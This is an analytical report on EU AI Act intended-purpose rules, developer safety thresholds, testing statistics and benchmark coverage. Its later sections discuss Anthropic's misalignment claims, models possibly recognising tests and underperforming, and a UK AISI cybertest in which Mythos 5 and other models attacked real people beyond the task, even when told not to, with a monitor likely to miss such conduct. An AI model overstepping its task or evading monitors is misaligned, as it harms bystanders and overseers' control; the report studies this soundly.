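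Developers write these thresholds themselves, much as a provider chooses its intended purpose. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic issues such reports every three to six months under the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. A threshold that the developer can change is still useful to outsiders if they can see when and why it changed, but it does not bind the developer as a statute would.

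### Why a claim based on limited capabilities expires

Anthropic's August report argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not want. In support, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds.

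Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put much less trust in the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and that Anthropic's methods might not have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

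Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. Because the company had an incentive to present its safeguards well in the report, doubts based on that report deserve weight.

If METR is right, Anthropic's claim depended mostly on one support, which weakens as the company improves its products. New models weaken it, but a model with fixed weights can also become more capable when given better tools, more computing time per answer or better surrounding software. By contrast, a car's declared limit of 5 millimetres of rain an hour does not change when engineers elsewhere build a faster car.

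Anthropic has tried to state in its safety claims when they stop applying. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic also applied to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", so it did not extend to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion even for the models it covered. Limiting a claim by capability is sensible, but it requires a way to rank models, and a new model that is weaker overall could still be stronger at the task the claim is about.

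The lifetime of such a claim depends on how far the model is from dangerous capability and on how quickly models improve. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose Anthropic had left a margin that would have lasted 12 months at the old pace. At the new pace it would last:

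12 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 6.3 months

Across the confidence interval, the figure ranges from about 4.3 months to 8 months, so the code's six-monthly updates would come barely in time or too late. The calculation is crude because benchmark points measure dangerous capability imperfectly and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

The August report's claims about misalignment centred on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model code-named Model 2. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic therefore already had at least one newer model when METR published its cautious agreement about the July models on 20 October.

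In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is supposed to give the company time to prepare, and a developer loses some of that time if it notices the crossing months later.

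Outsiders can check little of this. METR had much wider access for its November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A customer who wants to know whether Anthropic's models are still below a threshold has to rely on the company and the few people it gives access to, whereas an inspector can repeat a braking test on a wet track.

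The measurements are also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic's report acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. If a model deliberately performs badly when it suspects a test, the claim that it lacks a capability may already be false when the developer makes it.

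### Limiting the claim to a few severe harms

People who prefer declared purposes or operating conditions can object that no developer could test a claim that covers every use. The possible combinations of task, language, tool and user are too many to list, and the developer will never think of most of them. Hacker, Engel and Mauer made much the same objection to the Council's draft.

The sceptics' best answer is to limit the claim by harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the three threats that Anthropic's August report covers: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI tracks a similarly short list, and the Code of Practice lists four harms. For each harm, a developer can ask experts which steps are hardest and test whether the model helps with those. A model that gives no useful help with an essential step cannot take an attacker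 through the whole process, however many other things it does well. Existing benchmarks may not cover these harms adequately.

Even the limited claim is hard to establish, because testers make far fewer attempts than users will. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of every 1,000, and that attempts are independent. The chance that 300 test attempts all fail is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

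So the testers would probably see no failures. If malicious users then made 10,000 attempts, they could expect about ten successes. A developer can improve the odds by using testers who are likely to be more skilled than the attackers, or by setting its threshold well below the level that worries it, but neither method can make up for a scenario that nobody thought of.

Limiting the claim to severe harms also leaves out most of what goes wrong in ordinary use. No capability threshold covers a ranking tool that places good job applicants near the bottom of the list. A developer could soundly claim that its model is too limited to cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, while the same limits made the ranking tool unfair because it misread unusual CVs.

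For harms of that kind, the sceptics still need a declared purpose to judge performance against. But in cases of catastrophic misuse, a model that helps make a weapon is dangerous whatever its developer meant it for. The case against declared purpose is therefore strongest for the few harms that the code and the developers' frameworks already single out, and much weaker for the everyday decisions that Annex III covers.

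## Can a developer reduce its duties by declaring a narrower purpose?

The AI Act's rules on everyday decisions, such as whom to interview for a job, depend on the intended purpose that the provider itself declares for a system. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches no use listed there.

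Providers have an incentive to declare a narrower purpose. Suppose a vendor sells a general assistant that can draft letters, summarise reports and rank job applications. If the declared purpose includes recruitment, the vendor will have to manage the risks of that use and test for it before sale. If its documents rule recruitment out, it may have neither duty, even though the assistant will still rank applications for anyone who asks. CEE Legal Matters said some vendors were already adding such exclusions to their licence terms well before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

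Declaring a narrower purpose is often right. If the ranking company stops promising a tool for "any role, in any language" and declares it only for software jobs in Ireland, the product is still high-risk, but the company's claim now matches its tests. Narrowing becomes a problem when a developer removes a use from its documents but continues to earn money from it.

### Narrowing the function

A provider can also keep the same field of use but declare a smaller role for the system within it. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for a human assessment. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that meeting one of these conditions is enough, provided the system does not materially influence a decision in a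 way that could harm people.

The ranking company might therefore call its ranking "preparation" for the recruiter's judgement. This would almost certainly fail, because the exemption never covers profiling, and scoring people on their suitability for a job is a standard example of profiling. A tool that only puts CVs into a common format or finds duplicates is much more likely to be exempt. Adding a human reviewer would not exempt the ranking tool either, because under the draft guidelines human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

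The company could try selling two programs, one that extracts skills from CVs and another that turns the skills into scores. According to DLA Piper, the draft would have authorities assess the two programs together if their combination shapes the outcome. BSA, a lobby group for the business software industry, objects in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the maker of a harmless component could take on high-risk duties because of what someone else later builds with it. That concern is fair when an unrelated party builds the larger system, but it does not apply to a company that has divided up its own product.

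A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. A vendor that excludes recruitment altogether has no such records to file because, by its own account, the assistant was never covered by Annex III. The broader exclusion therefore leaves inspectors with fewer records to check.

### Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft guidelines

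The European Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026. Paragraph 10 restates the Act's definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers with several contexts in mind to describe each one. Paragraph 13 leaves the classification to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities, and paragraph 14 lists the ways someone else can take over a provider's duties.

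Paragraph 12 deals with general-purpose systems. An authority would look at everything the provider has written, including contracts, usage policies and advertising. If these documents offer the system for almost any task or setting and do not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the purpose as including those uses, which would make the system high-risk.

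Under the same paragraph, an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" provides for or promotes the excluded use. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent in all the provider's materials.

If the vendor's policy forbids recruitment but a video on its website shows a manager asking the assistant for the five best applicants, the exclusion fails. It probably succeeds if the vendor deletes the video and repeats the exclusion in its instructions and sales material. The case is harder if the vendor advertises help with "all your office work" and excludes recruitment only in its policy. The advertisement doesn't mention recruitment, but recruitment is office work, and the requirement that all materials be consistent suggests that the vendor should state the exclusion there too. DLA Piper thinks this may set a high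 bar, since many vendors openly market their assistants for human resources.

Two days after the draft appeared, Smith (2026) stated its consequence in the title *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. He observed that this changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. The presumption applies only by default, so a vendor can still avoid it by limiting its product consistently.

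CEE Legal Matters raised another case, that of a vendor who forbids CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. Paragraph 12 does not address this. If those clients have their own contract and instructions, an authority could reasonably treat their version as a separate system with its own purpose. If they use the ordinary product and the vendor has quietly allowed them to screen CVs, the vendor has not excluded that use consistently.

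### Is a foreseeable use inside or outside the purpose?

Paragraph 10 places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. But under paragraph 12, the purpose of a broadly presented system includes high-risk uses "in particular" where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Anyone can foresee that employers will use a general assistant to screen applicants. Such screening could therefore count as misuse under paragraph 10 and as part of the purpose under paragraph 12.

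The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry made this objection in July 2026, arguing that paragraph 12 makes the two concepts hard to tell apart. It asked for sample wording, examples and a checklist. BSA went further in its September paper, arguing that the draft turns a test of purpose into a test of capability, because a general-purpose system can by nature serve many high-risk uses. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about foreseeability.

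The two paragraphs are compatible if an authority first asks what the vendor declared and only then considers foreseeability. A vendor that offers its assistant for any task has declared recruitment as a use, in very general words, and foreseeability only helps the authority decide which of the countless possible uses to take seriously. If the vendor has consistently excluded recruitment, the first condition is not met, and screening applicants is misuse, as paragraph 10 implies. The Commission should state this order in the final text, because "in particular" does not mean "only", and an authority could read the draft as making foreseeability sufficient.

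On this reading, BSA's proposed deletion would change fairly little, since the sentence before it already makes a broadly presented system high-risk. BSA also overstates the draft's demands by describing a duty to prevent every high-risk use, which no provider could meet. Paragraph 12 concerns what the provider states and shows in its documents.

Dantas, writing as a member of the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, defends paragraph 12 in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* and also treats it as a technical demand. He argues that vendors can block high-risk uses of their models because they have already trained them to refuse requests for help with weapons, and he wants "a real exclusion, not a disclaimer". His rule may be better than the Commission's, but it is stricter. A vendor with consistent documents and no technical block would probably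 satisfy paragraph 12 as drafted, unless the product had features that encouraged the use, such as a ready-made template for ranking CVs.

In its formal response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA asked the Commission to take contractual limits into account and to give examples of sufficient limits. The request for examples is reasonable, since a vendor cannot tell from the draft how often it must repeat an exclusion. But BSA also wants to exempt any general-purpose system whose vendor clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Almost every general assistant fits that description, including one that many recruiters buy.

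The Commission has not settled any of this. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that it had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026. The Commission also promised separate guidelines on Article 25, which governs how duties pass along the supply chain. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that these would come during 2026, but they did not appear to have been published by early December.

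### An employer uses a forbidden assistant

Suppose that in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have started to apply to recruitment, an employer in Dublin receives 400 applications. It has not bought the ranking tool, and a recruiter instead uploads the CVs to the company's general assistant and asks for the best 20. The assistant's vendor has excluded recruitment in its policy, instructions and advertising.

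The assistant was not high-risk when the vendor sold it. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The employer is therefore the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, and the vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reads the article the same way and adds that a company can also become a provider by creating an agent to sift CVs.

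The employer may not know that this has happened. An article in CEE Legal Matters quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, as saying that these provisions could be a "massive time bomb". Management might find out only when a rejected applicant uses data-protection law to ask how the company reached its decision. It is unclear whether one employee's misuse is enough. An authority would probably treat a recruiter's misuse on a single afternoon differently from a company's regular practice, but Article 25 sets no such threshold.

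A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the lower figure applies, so a small employer with a turnover of €20 million would risk a fine of at most €600,000.

The result changes if the vendor excluded recruitment but still advertised the assistant for choosing applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the system's purpose then already included recruitment, so the employer has not modified anything. The employer is a deployer, and the vendor has the provider's duties. Paragraph 12 therefore affects both whether testing is required and who must do it.

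BSA disagrees, arguing that any customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use changes its purpose under Article 25(1)(c) and should alone be responsible. It has a good argument that regulators and users benefit from one identifiable provider, and that a vendor may be unable to see what its customers do. But if the vendor's own advertising suggested the use, the customer has hardly changed the product's purpose.

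The vendor could also argue from the wording of the Act's Article 25(1)(c), which covers a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". The vendor is the first to classify the system. If it wrongly classified its assistant as not high-risk, it could claim that the condition is met and that the employer became the provider. Accepting this argument would reward the vendor for its own mistake, so an authority should resist it, and the promised guidelines could rule it out.

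### The help a new provider may not get

The Dublin employer now has duties it can hardly carry out alone. It does not know what data the vendor used in training or where the assistant tends to fail, and it may be unable to run large tests through an ordinary office account.

Article 25(2) is meant to solve this problem by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending regulation of July 2026, made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. According to Legal 500, a breach can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

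But the amendment kept an exemption from this duty for original providers that have made it clear that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. The vendor in the example could therefore decline to send the employer anything, assuming that its exclusion of recruitment counts as such a statement.

| What the vendor declared | Class when sold, under the draft | Provider when the employer screens applicants | What the vendor owes |
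|---|---|---|---|
| A general assistant, with recruitment and other high-risk uses excluded in all materials | Not high-risk | The employer | No cooperation under Article 25(2) |
| A tool for drafting letters, with nothing said about high-risk use | Not high-risk | The employer | Documentation, known limitations and access for testing |
| A general assistant, with high-risk uses excluded in the terms but recruitment shown in the advertising | High-risk | The vendor | A provider's full duties |
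| A general assistant for any task, with no exclusions | High-risk | The vendor | A provider's full duties |

The exemption has a sensible rationale. A vendor that honestly rules out a use should not have to help people who ignore that restriction, or open its technical files to any customer that breaks the contract. Without the exemption, a vendor that did not want its system used for recruitment would still have to prepare for that use.

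However, the exemption does not require the vendor to enforce its exclusion. A vendor could know from its own records that many customers use the assistant to screen applicants, continue to charge them, and refuse to tell them how the assistant fails. One sentence clearly excluding that use would still exempt the vendor from both testing for it and cooperating with those customers. The law would still require testing, but by a company that lacks the information to do it well. Legislators could have limited the exemption to vendors that take reasonable steps to stop forbidden uses they know about.

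The drafting is also odd because, read literally, the exemption sets aside all of Article 25(2), including the sentence that ends the original vendor's status as provider of the changed system. That would leave a careful vendor worse off than a careless one. The exemption goes on to mention only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, so it was probably meant to remove only those.

Article 25(4) might give the Dublin employer another route to the information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI systems, models or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It does not exempt suppliers that excluded high-risk use. The ranking company can rely on this when it licenses its language model expressly for recruitment. The employer would have to argue that a vendor "supplies" a system for a purpose it has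 forbidden, and the vendor would presumably refuse to sign.

### How medical-device law treats the stated purpose

Makers of medical devices have for decades had the same incentive to declare a narrow purpose. The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on what the AI Act means, considered it in *Brain Products* (C-219/11), decided in 2012. BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. A competitor asked the German courts to stop the sales because BioSemi had not certified the system as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use.

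The Court held that a product for investigating a "physiological process" is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even though the directive then in force listed such investigation among the purposes of a medical device without saying it had to be medical. The Court reasoned that sports equipment that measures how the body is working would otherwise need certification for no good reason.

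The judgment helps developers who want to narrow their purpose, because a product's ability to do medical work was not enough to make it a medical device. BSA's complaint about a capability test is consistent with that. But the Court was interpreting a definition and did not have to decide whether BioSemi meant what it said. Promotional material also counted towards the intended purpose, as it still does under the present rules, so a maker could not rely on a disclaimer alone if its brochure was aimed at hospitals.

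In *Snitem* (C-329/16), decided in 2017, the manufacturer, Philips France, wanted its software to count as a medical device. France required prescription software to have a national certificate, and Philips and a trade association argued that software already certified as a medical device under EU law should not need one. The Philips software used a patient's own data to detect unsuitable drugs, dangerous combinations and excessive doses. The Court held that this function made it a medical device, even though it did not act directly on the patient's body. General-purpose software does not become a medical device merely because a hospital uses it.

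The Court also held that if a program contains some modules with a medical purpose and others without one, only the medical modules are subject to the medical-device rules. Applied to AI, this approach would let a vendor certify a recruitment module without certifying the rest of its assistant, which seems more proportionate than treating the whole assistant as high-risk. It works only if the modules are separate, and a language model that ranks CVs and drafts letters through the same text box has no separate recruitment module to certify.

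Britain's medical-device regulator, the MHRA, published guidance in 2023 on how to write an intended purpose for medical software. The regulator asks manufacturers to describe the device's structure and function, the people whose data or condition it deals with, its users and the setting where they will use it. For the ranking tool, this would mean stating its inputs and outputs, which applicants it covers, who reads the ranking and at what stage of hiring. The description "an assistant for businesses" would leave out almost all of this information.

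Such a detailed description makes strategic narrowing easier to detect, because an inspector can compare each part with the product and its customers. The MHRA's separate guidance on medical apps also rejects a general disclaimer that a product "is not a medical device" if its labelling or advertising makes medical claims. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft applies much the same principle to AI, so the principle is less new than its critics suggest.

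### Why a narrower ODD costs the maker something

A carmaker can also reduce its testing work by declaring a narrower ODD. In the earlier example, one event needed 72 test versions, spread evenly over three levels of rain. If the carmaker excludes the heaviest rain, it has 48 versions left to test inside the ODD.

But the carmaker must then prevent the car from driving itself in that rain. Owners lose the feature on wet days, reviewers complain, and a competitor whose car can handle the rain can advertise that. The carmaker therefore has a commercial reason to declare as wide a domain as its evidence supports. A narrow ODD does change what the car does, but it is not automatically safer, since a person has to drive in the excluded rain and may do it worse than the car would have.

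The assistant's vendor gives up much less. If it excludes recruitment in every document, it loses only the customers who read the documents and follow them. It keeps the rest, and the assistant works as well for them as before. The vendor would give up more if the assistant declined to rank applicants, as the ranking tool does when a condition in its ODD-style declaration isn't met.

An authority that doubts an exclusion could look at what the vendor gave up because of it. If a vendor that excludes recruitment has turned away recruitment agencies and removed its CV templates, it probably meant the exclusion. But if its sales team still earns commission on contracts with recruitment agencies, the authority has good reason to include recruitment in the intended purpose.

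## Do the tests cover the declared conditions?

Suppose the ranking company declares its tool for English-language applications for software jobs in Ireland, and tests it on 3,000 applications drawn at random from those conditions. Experienced recruiters check the results for serious errors, where an applicant they would clearly have interviewed is ranked near the bottom of a list, and find none. How high could the error rate still be?

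If the tool makes a serious error in 0.1% of cases and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 tests is:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean result would be even less likely at any higher error rate, so the company can put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three because the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n after n independent tests without an error. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

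Now suppose that only 70% of the applications employers upload fall inside the tested conditions. The rest are in German, or for nursing jobs, and nobody knows how the tool handles them. The upper limit on the overall error rate is then:

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 100% ≈ 30%

This figure is a worst case. The tool probably doesn't fail on every German CV, but the company has no test that rules this out and would need other evidence to justify a lower figure. Its claim is well supported in the tested conditions but has almost no support outside them.

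More testing of the same kind would barely help. With 30,000 clean tests on Irish software jobs, the overall limit would still be about 30%. But 300 clean tests drawn at random from the other applications would put the error rate there below about 1%, and the overall limit would fall to 0.37%. (Both limits now have to hold, so the company's confidence would be nearer 90% than 95%.)

The 0.1% figure also depends on the tests being random and independent. If the 3,000 applications were for only 30 vacancies, one oddly written job description could spoil 100 rankings. In the extreme case, where the tool gets every application for a vacancy right or every one wrong, the company has effectively run only 30 tests, and the limit rises to about 10%. If the applications came from three large employers that agreed to share their data, the formula gives no limit for smaller firms.

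A clean result also goes out of date, as it would once most applicants wrote their CVs with a chatbot.

### From a declared purpose to a measured number

The calculation assumed that everyone agrees on what a serious error is. The AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the Commission explained in its request for standards that accuracy here means the ability to do the intended task, not the statistical measure of the same name. So a provider has to turn a description of the system's purpose into a number. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices this involves: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what score is good enough.

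Their worked example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. They begin with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If two moles in every 1,000 were melanomas, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also be right 99.8% of the time, but it would miss every melanoma.

Better metrics separate the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of melanomas that the software finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A missed melanoma can kill the patient, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry, so the provider has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed cancer. It could build that number into the metric, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that doing so assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which many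 people would dispute.

Combining the metrics can hide that decision. A common combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Take two hypothetical programs:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed, out of 1,000 melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 95% | 20% | 0.33 | 50 |
| Program B | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 400 |

Program B has a much better F1 score but misses eight times as many cancers. A hospital that saw only F1 would probably buy the wrong program. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest reporting the metrics separately, though they add that the provider still has to balance them when it sets a threshold for each. The Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures for particular groups of people but don't explicitly require separate metrics.

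The declared conditions matter most when the software is tested. The test pictures should resemble those it will process in use, which may come from several makes of camera and from patients of every age and skin type. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the test data as in the full data set. This becomes difficult when characteristics are combined, since two sexes, five age bands and six skin types make 60 groups. To show that the software misses less than about 1% of melanomas in each group, a developer would need 300 melanomas from every group, 18,000 in all, and the software could not miss any of them. In practice developers balance each characteristic separately, and may never learn how the software performs on, say, older women with dark skin.

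Several pictures often come from one patient, so they are not independent, just as 100 applications for one vacancy are not. The developer can split the data by patient instead of by picture, but this makes it harder to balance the other characteristics. It can also estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets from its own data and recording how much the score varies. Bootstrapping is useful for a small sample, but it provides no information about patients who were never in the data. A developer with no pictures of dark skin could therefore report a narrow margin of error and be badly wrong about a large part of the population.

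The last choice, the threshold, depends heavily on what the software is used for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. Software that replaced those checks would have to outperform the dermatologists. If it only gave general practitioners a second opinion about other patients, a lower score might be enough.

A provider therefore settles some of these choices when it writes its intended purpose, provided the purpose is specific enough. "Detects melanoma" settles almost none of them. If the purpose is "helps general practitioners decide which adults to refer to a dermatologist", the test should use pictures of adults seen in general practice and measure whether the software improves referral decisions. That wording still leaves open how many missed cancers are tolerable.

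### Average human accuracy as a minimum

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that uniform thresholds can work across all high-risk uses, but Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, thinks a general principle is possible. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and members including Amazon and Microsoft supported the project or gave input.

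Under his principle, a system should do at least as well as the alternatives in common use. If people normally do the task, the minimum is their average accuracy. If conventional software already does it better than people, the minimum is that software's accuracy. Other AI systems count as alternatives only once their level of accuracy has become established, so that one company's breakthrough does not immediately make every competitor unlawful. A provider that met the standard could be presumed to comply, while one that fell short would have to prove that the benefits to society outweighed the risks.

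This would give an authority a more definite criterion than "appropriate". It could work reasonably well for melanoma, because a laboratory can examine the removed mole and establish the correct diagnosis. People would still argue about whether average dermatologists are a high enough standard, and about what to do with software that has higher recall than they do but lower precision.

The ranking tool is much harder to test. An employer learns how good an applicant is only by hiring them, so nobody can count the good applicants whom recruiters wrongly rejected. Comparing the tool's rankings with recruiters' choices measures agreement, so a tool that exactly reproduced the choices of biased recruiters would get a perfect score. Schnurr's fallback for tasks with no accepted measure of accuracy is that the system should be accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users or a subgroup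 of them. But the ranking tool's users are recruiters, so the fallback, read literally, leaves out the applicants, who bear most of the risk.

His proposals on disclosure are easier to apply. He would sort the information for deployers into three categories:

- the system's characteristics, capabilities and limits of performance
- possible risks, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that make it work worse
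- whatever deployers need in order to interpret its outputs

He suggests basing the instructions for use on model cards, with two additions. Providers would document risks and the factors behind them consistently, and would explain how the model fits into the larger system and what other processing affects the output. The second addition would matter for the ranking company, because its own scoring comes between the language model and the list a recruiter sees.

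Schnurr also wants standards for each field of use to offer agreed metrics, test procedures and perhaps test data. If every maker of recruitment software tested on the same job applications, an employer could compare two products. But the makers would have a strong incentive to tune their products to those applications, so somebody would have to keep replacing the test set.

### How much of the Code of Practice do public benchmarks cover?

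For the most capable general-purpose models, the conditions a test should cover come partly from the Code of Practice and its list of severe harms. But developers often publish results as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how many of those questions relate to the code's risks.

The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. The code lists properties that can make a model dangerous, and the researchers used 13 capabilities, such as planning far ahead, and nine tendencies, such as discriminating.

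Human experts labelled 597 of the questions with the properties each one tested. The researchers then gave the same questions to three language models and picked the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole collection. The experts then decided which properties contribute to each of the code's four main harms, because the code does not connect them.

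| Harm | Questions counted | Share of the collection | Questions on the most direct capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such threats |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

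The 88.2% for manipulation mostly reflects how questions were counted. Nearly all of those questions test whether a model makes things up or shows bias. Many come from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, where any wrong answer counted as making something up. The total is also too high if one question can count twice, which seems to be the case because the labels across all categories add up to about 213,000. Only 642 questions test manipulation itself, so coverage is thin even for the best-covered harm.

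The other rows have the same weakness. Most of the 844 questions under loss of control concern conflict with human values. Prandi and colleagues found that these largely test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could therefore answer all of them correctly and still ignore its instructions.

The study is weaker evidence against developers than against benchmarks. It left out coding tests, which are relevant to cyberattacks, and SecureBio, a specialist biology test that its own review found OpenAI and Anthropic using. It also could not include confidential work by outside evaluators. Its figures describe the benchmarks in public use in mid-2025, and leading developers have since used dedicated tests for several of these harms to judge their models against capability thresholds. The study still supports the narrower conclusion that general benchmark scores, however many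 questions they are based on, cannot justify a provider's claims about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

### Testing Claude Mythos 5 with the safeguards off

A better test of cyber risk asks a model to break into a simulated computer network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a test in July 2026 on seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave the models open internet access and switched off their developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour. Both settings were common practice, because evaluators want to know the most a capable attacker could get out of a model.

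In some runs the models went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI is right that its test set-up does not reflect how the public gets these models, because the public version, Claude Fable 5, has the cyber safeguards that the test removed. But Anthropic also gives a small number of trusted partners a version with the relevant safeguards lifted, and for them the test is much closer to real use.

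For both products, the test shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it would happen. The 21% rate for Fable 5 (nine of 43 runs) comes from one difficult challenge, and AISI reports that some prompts wrongly led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Quoting 21% as Fable 5's failure rate would repeat the ranking company's mistake in the opposite direction.

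If skilled testers cannot elicit harmful behaviour from a model without safeguards, that result can support a claim about the finished product, because ordinary users with the same tools should do no better. If the testers succeed, the result is weaker evidence about the product, because its safeguards might have stopped the behaviour and the test cannot show whether they would have.

Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately (quoted in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, The Indian Express). That may be correct, but an earlier incident gives reason to test it. AISI's October account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), cites Anthropic's analysis of that incident, in which one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the model's conduct because the model's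 faulty reasoning made it look justified.

Anthropic also accepts that the underlying failures may not be specific to cyber incidents. A filter for cyberattacks would do little to stop an agent from misleading people while it negotiated a contract or arranged interviews. That AISI switched the cyber filters off is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the result for work of that kind.

The institute's follow-up experiments, all in simulation, bear on how to choose test conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its own progress to include evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the test, then let it continue. They also asked it about the attack, and as they added evidence, it more often answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. With 16 such edits, it still attacked in every sample they observed. When they added a section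 telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would do harm.

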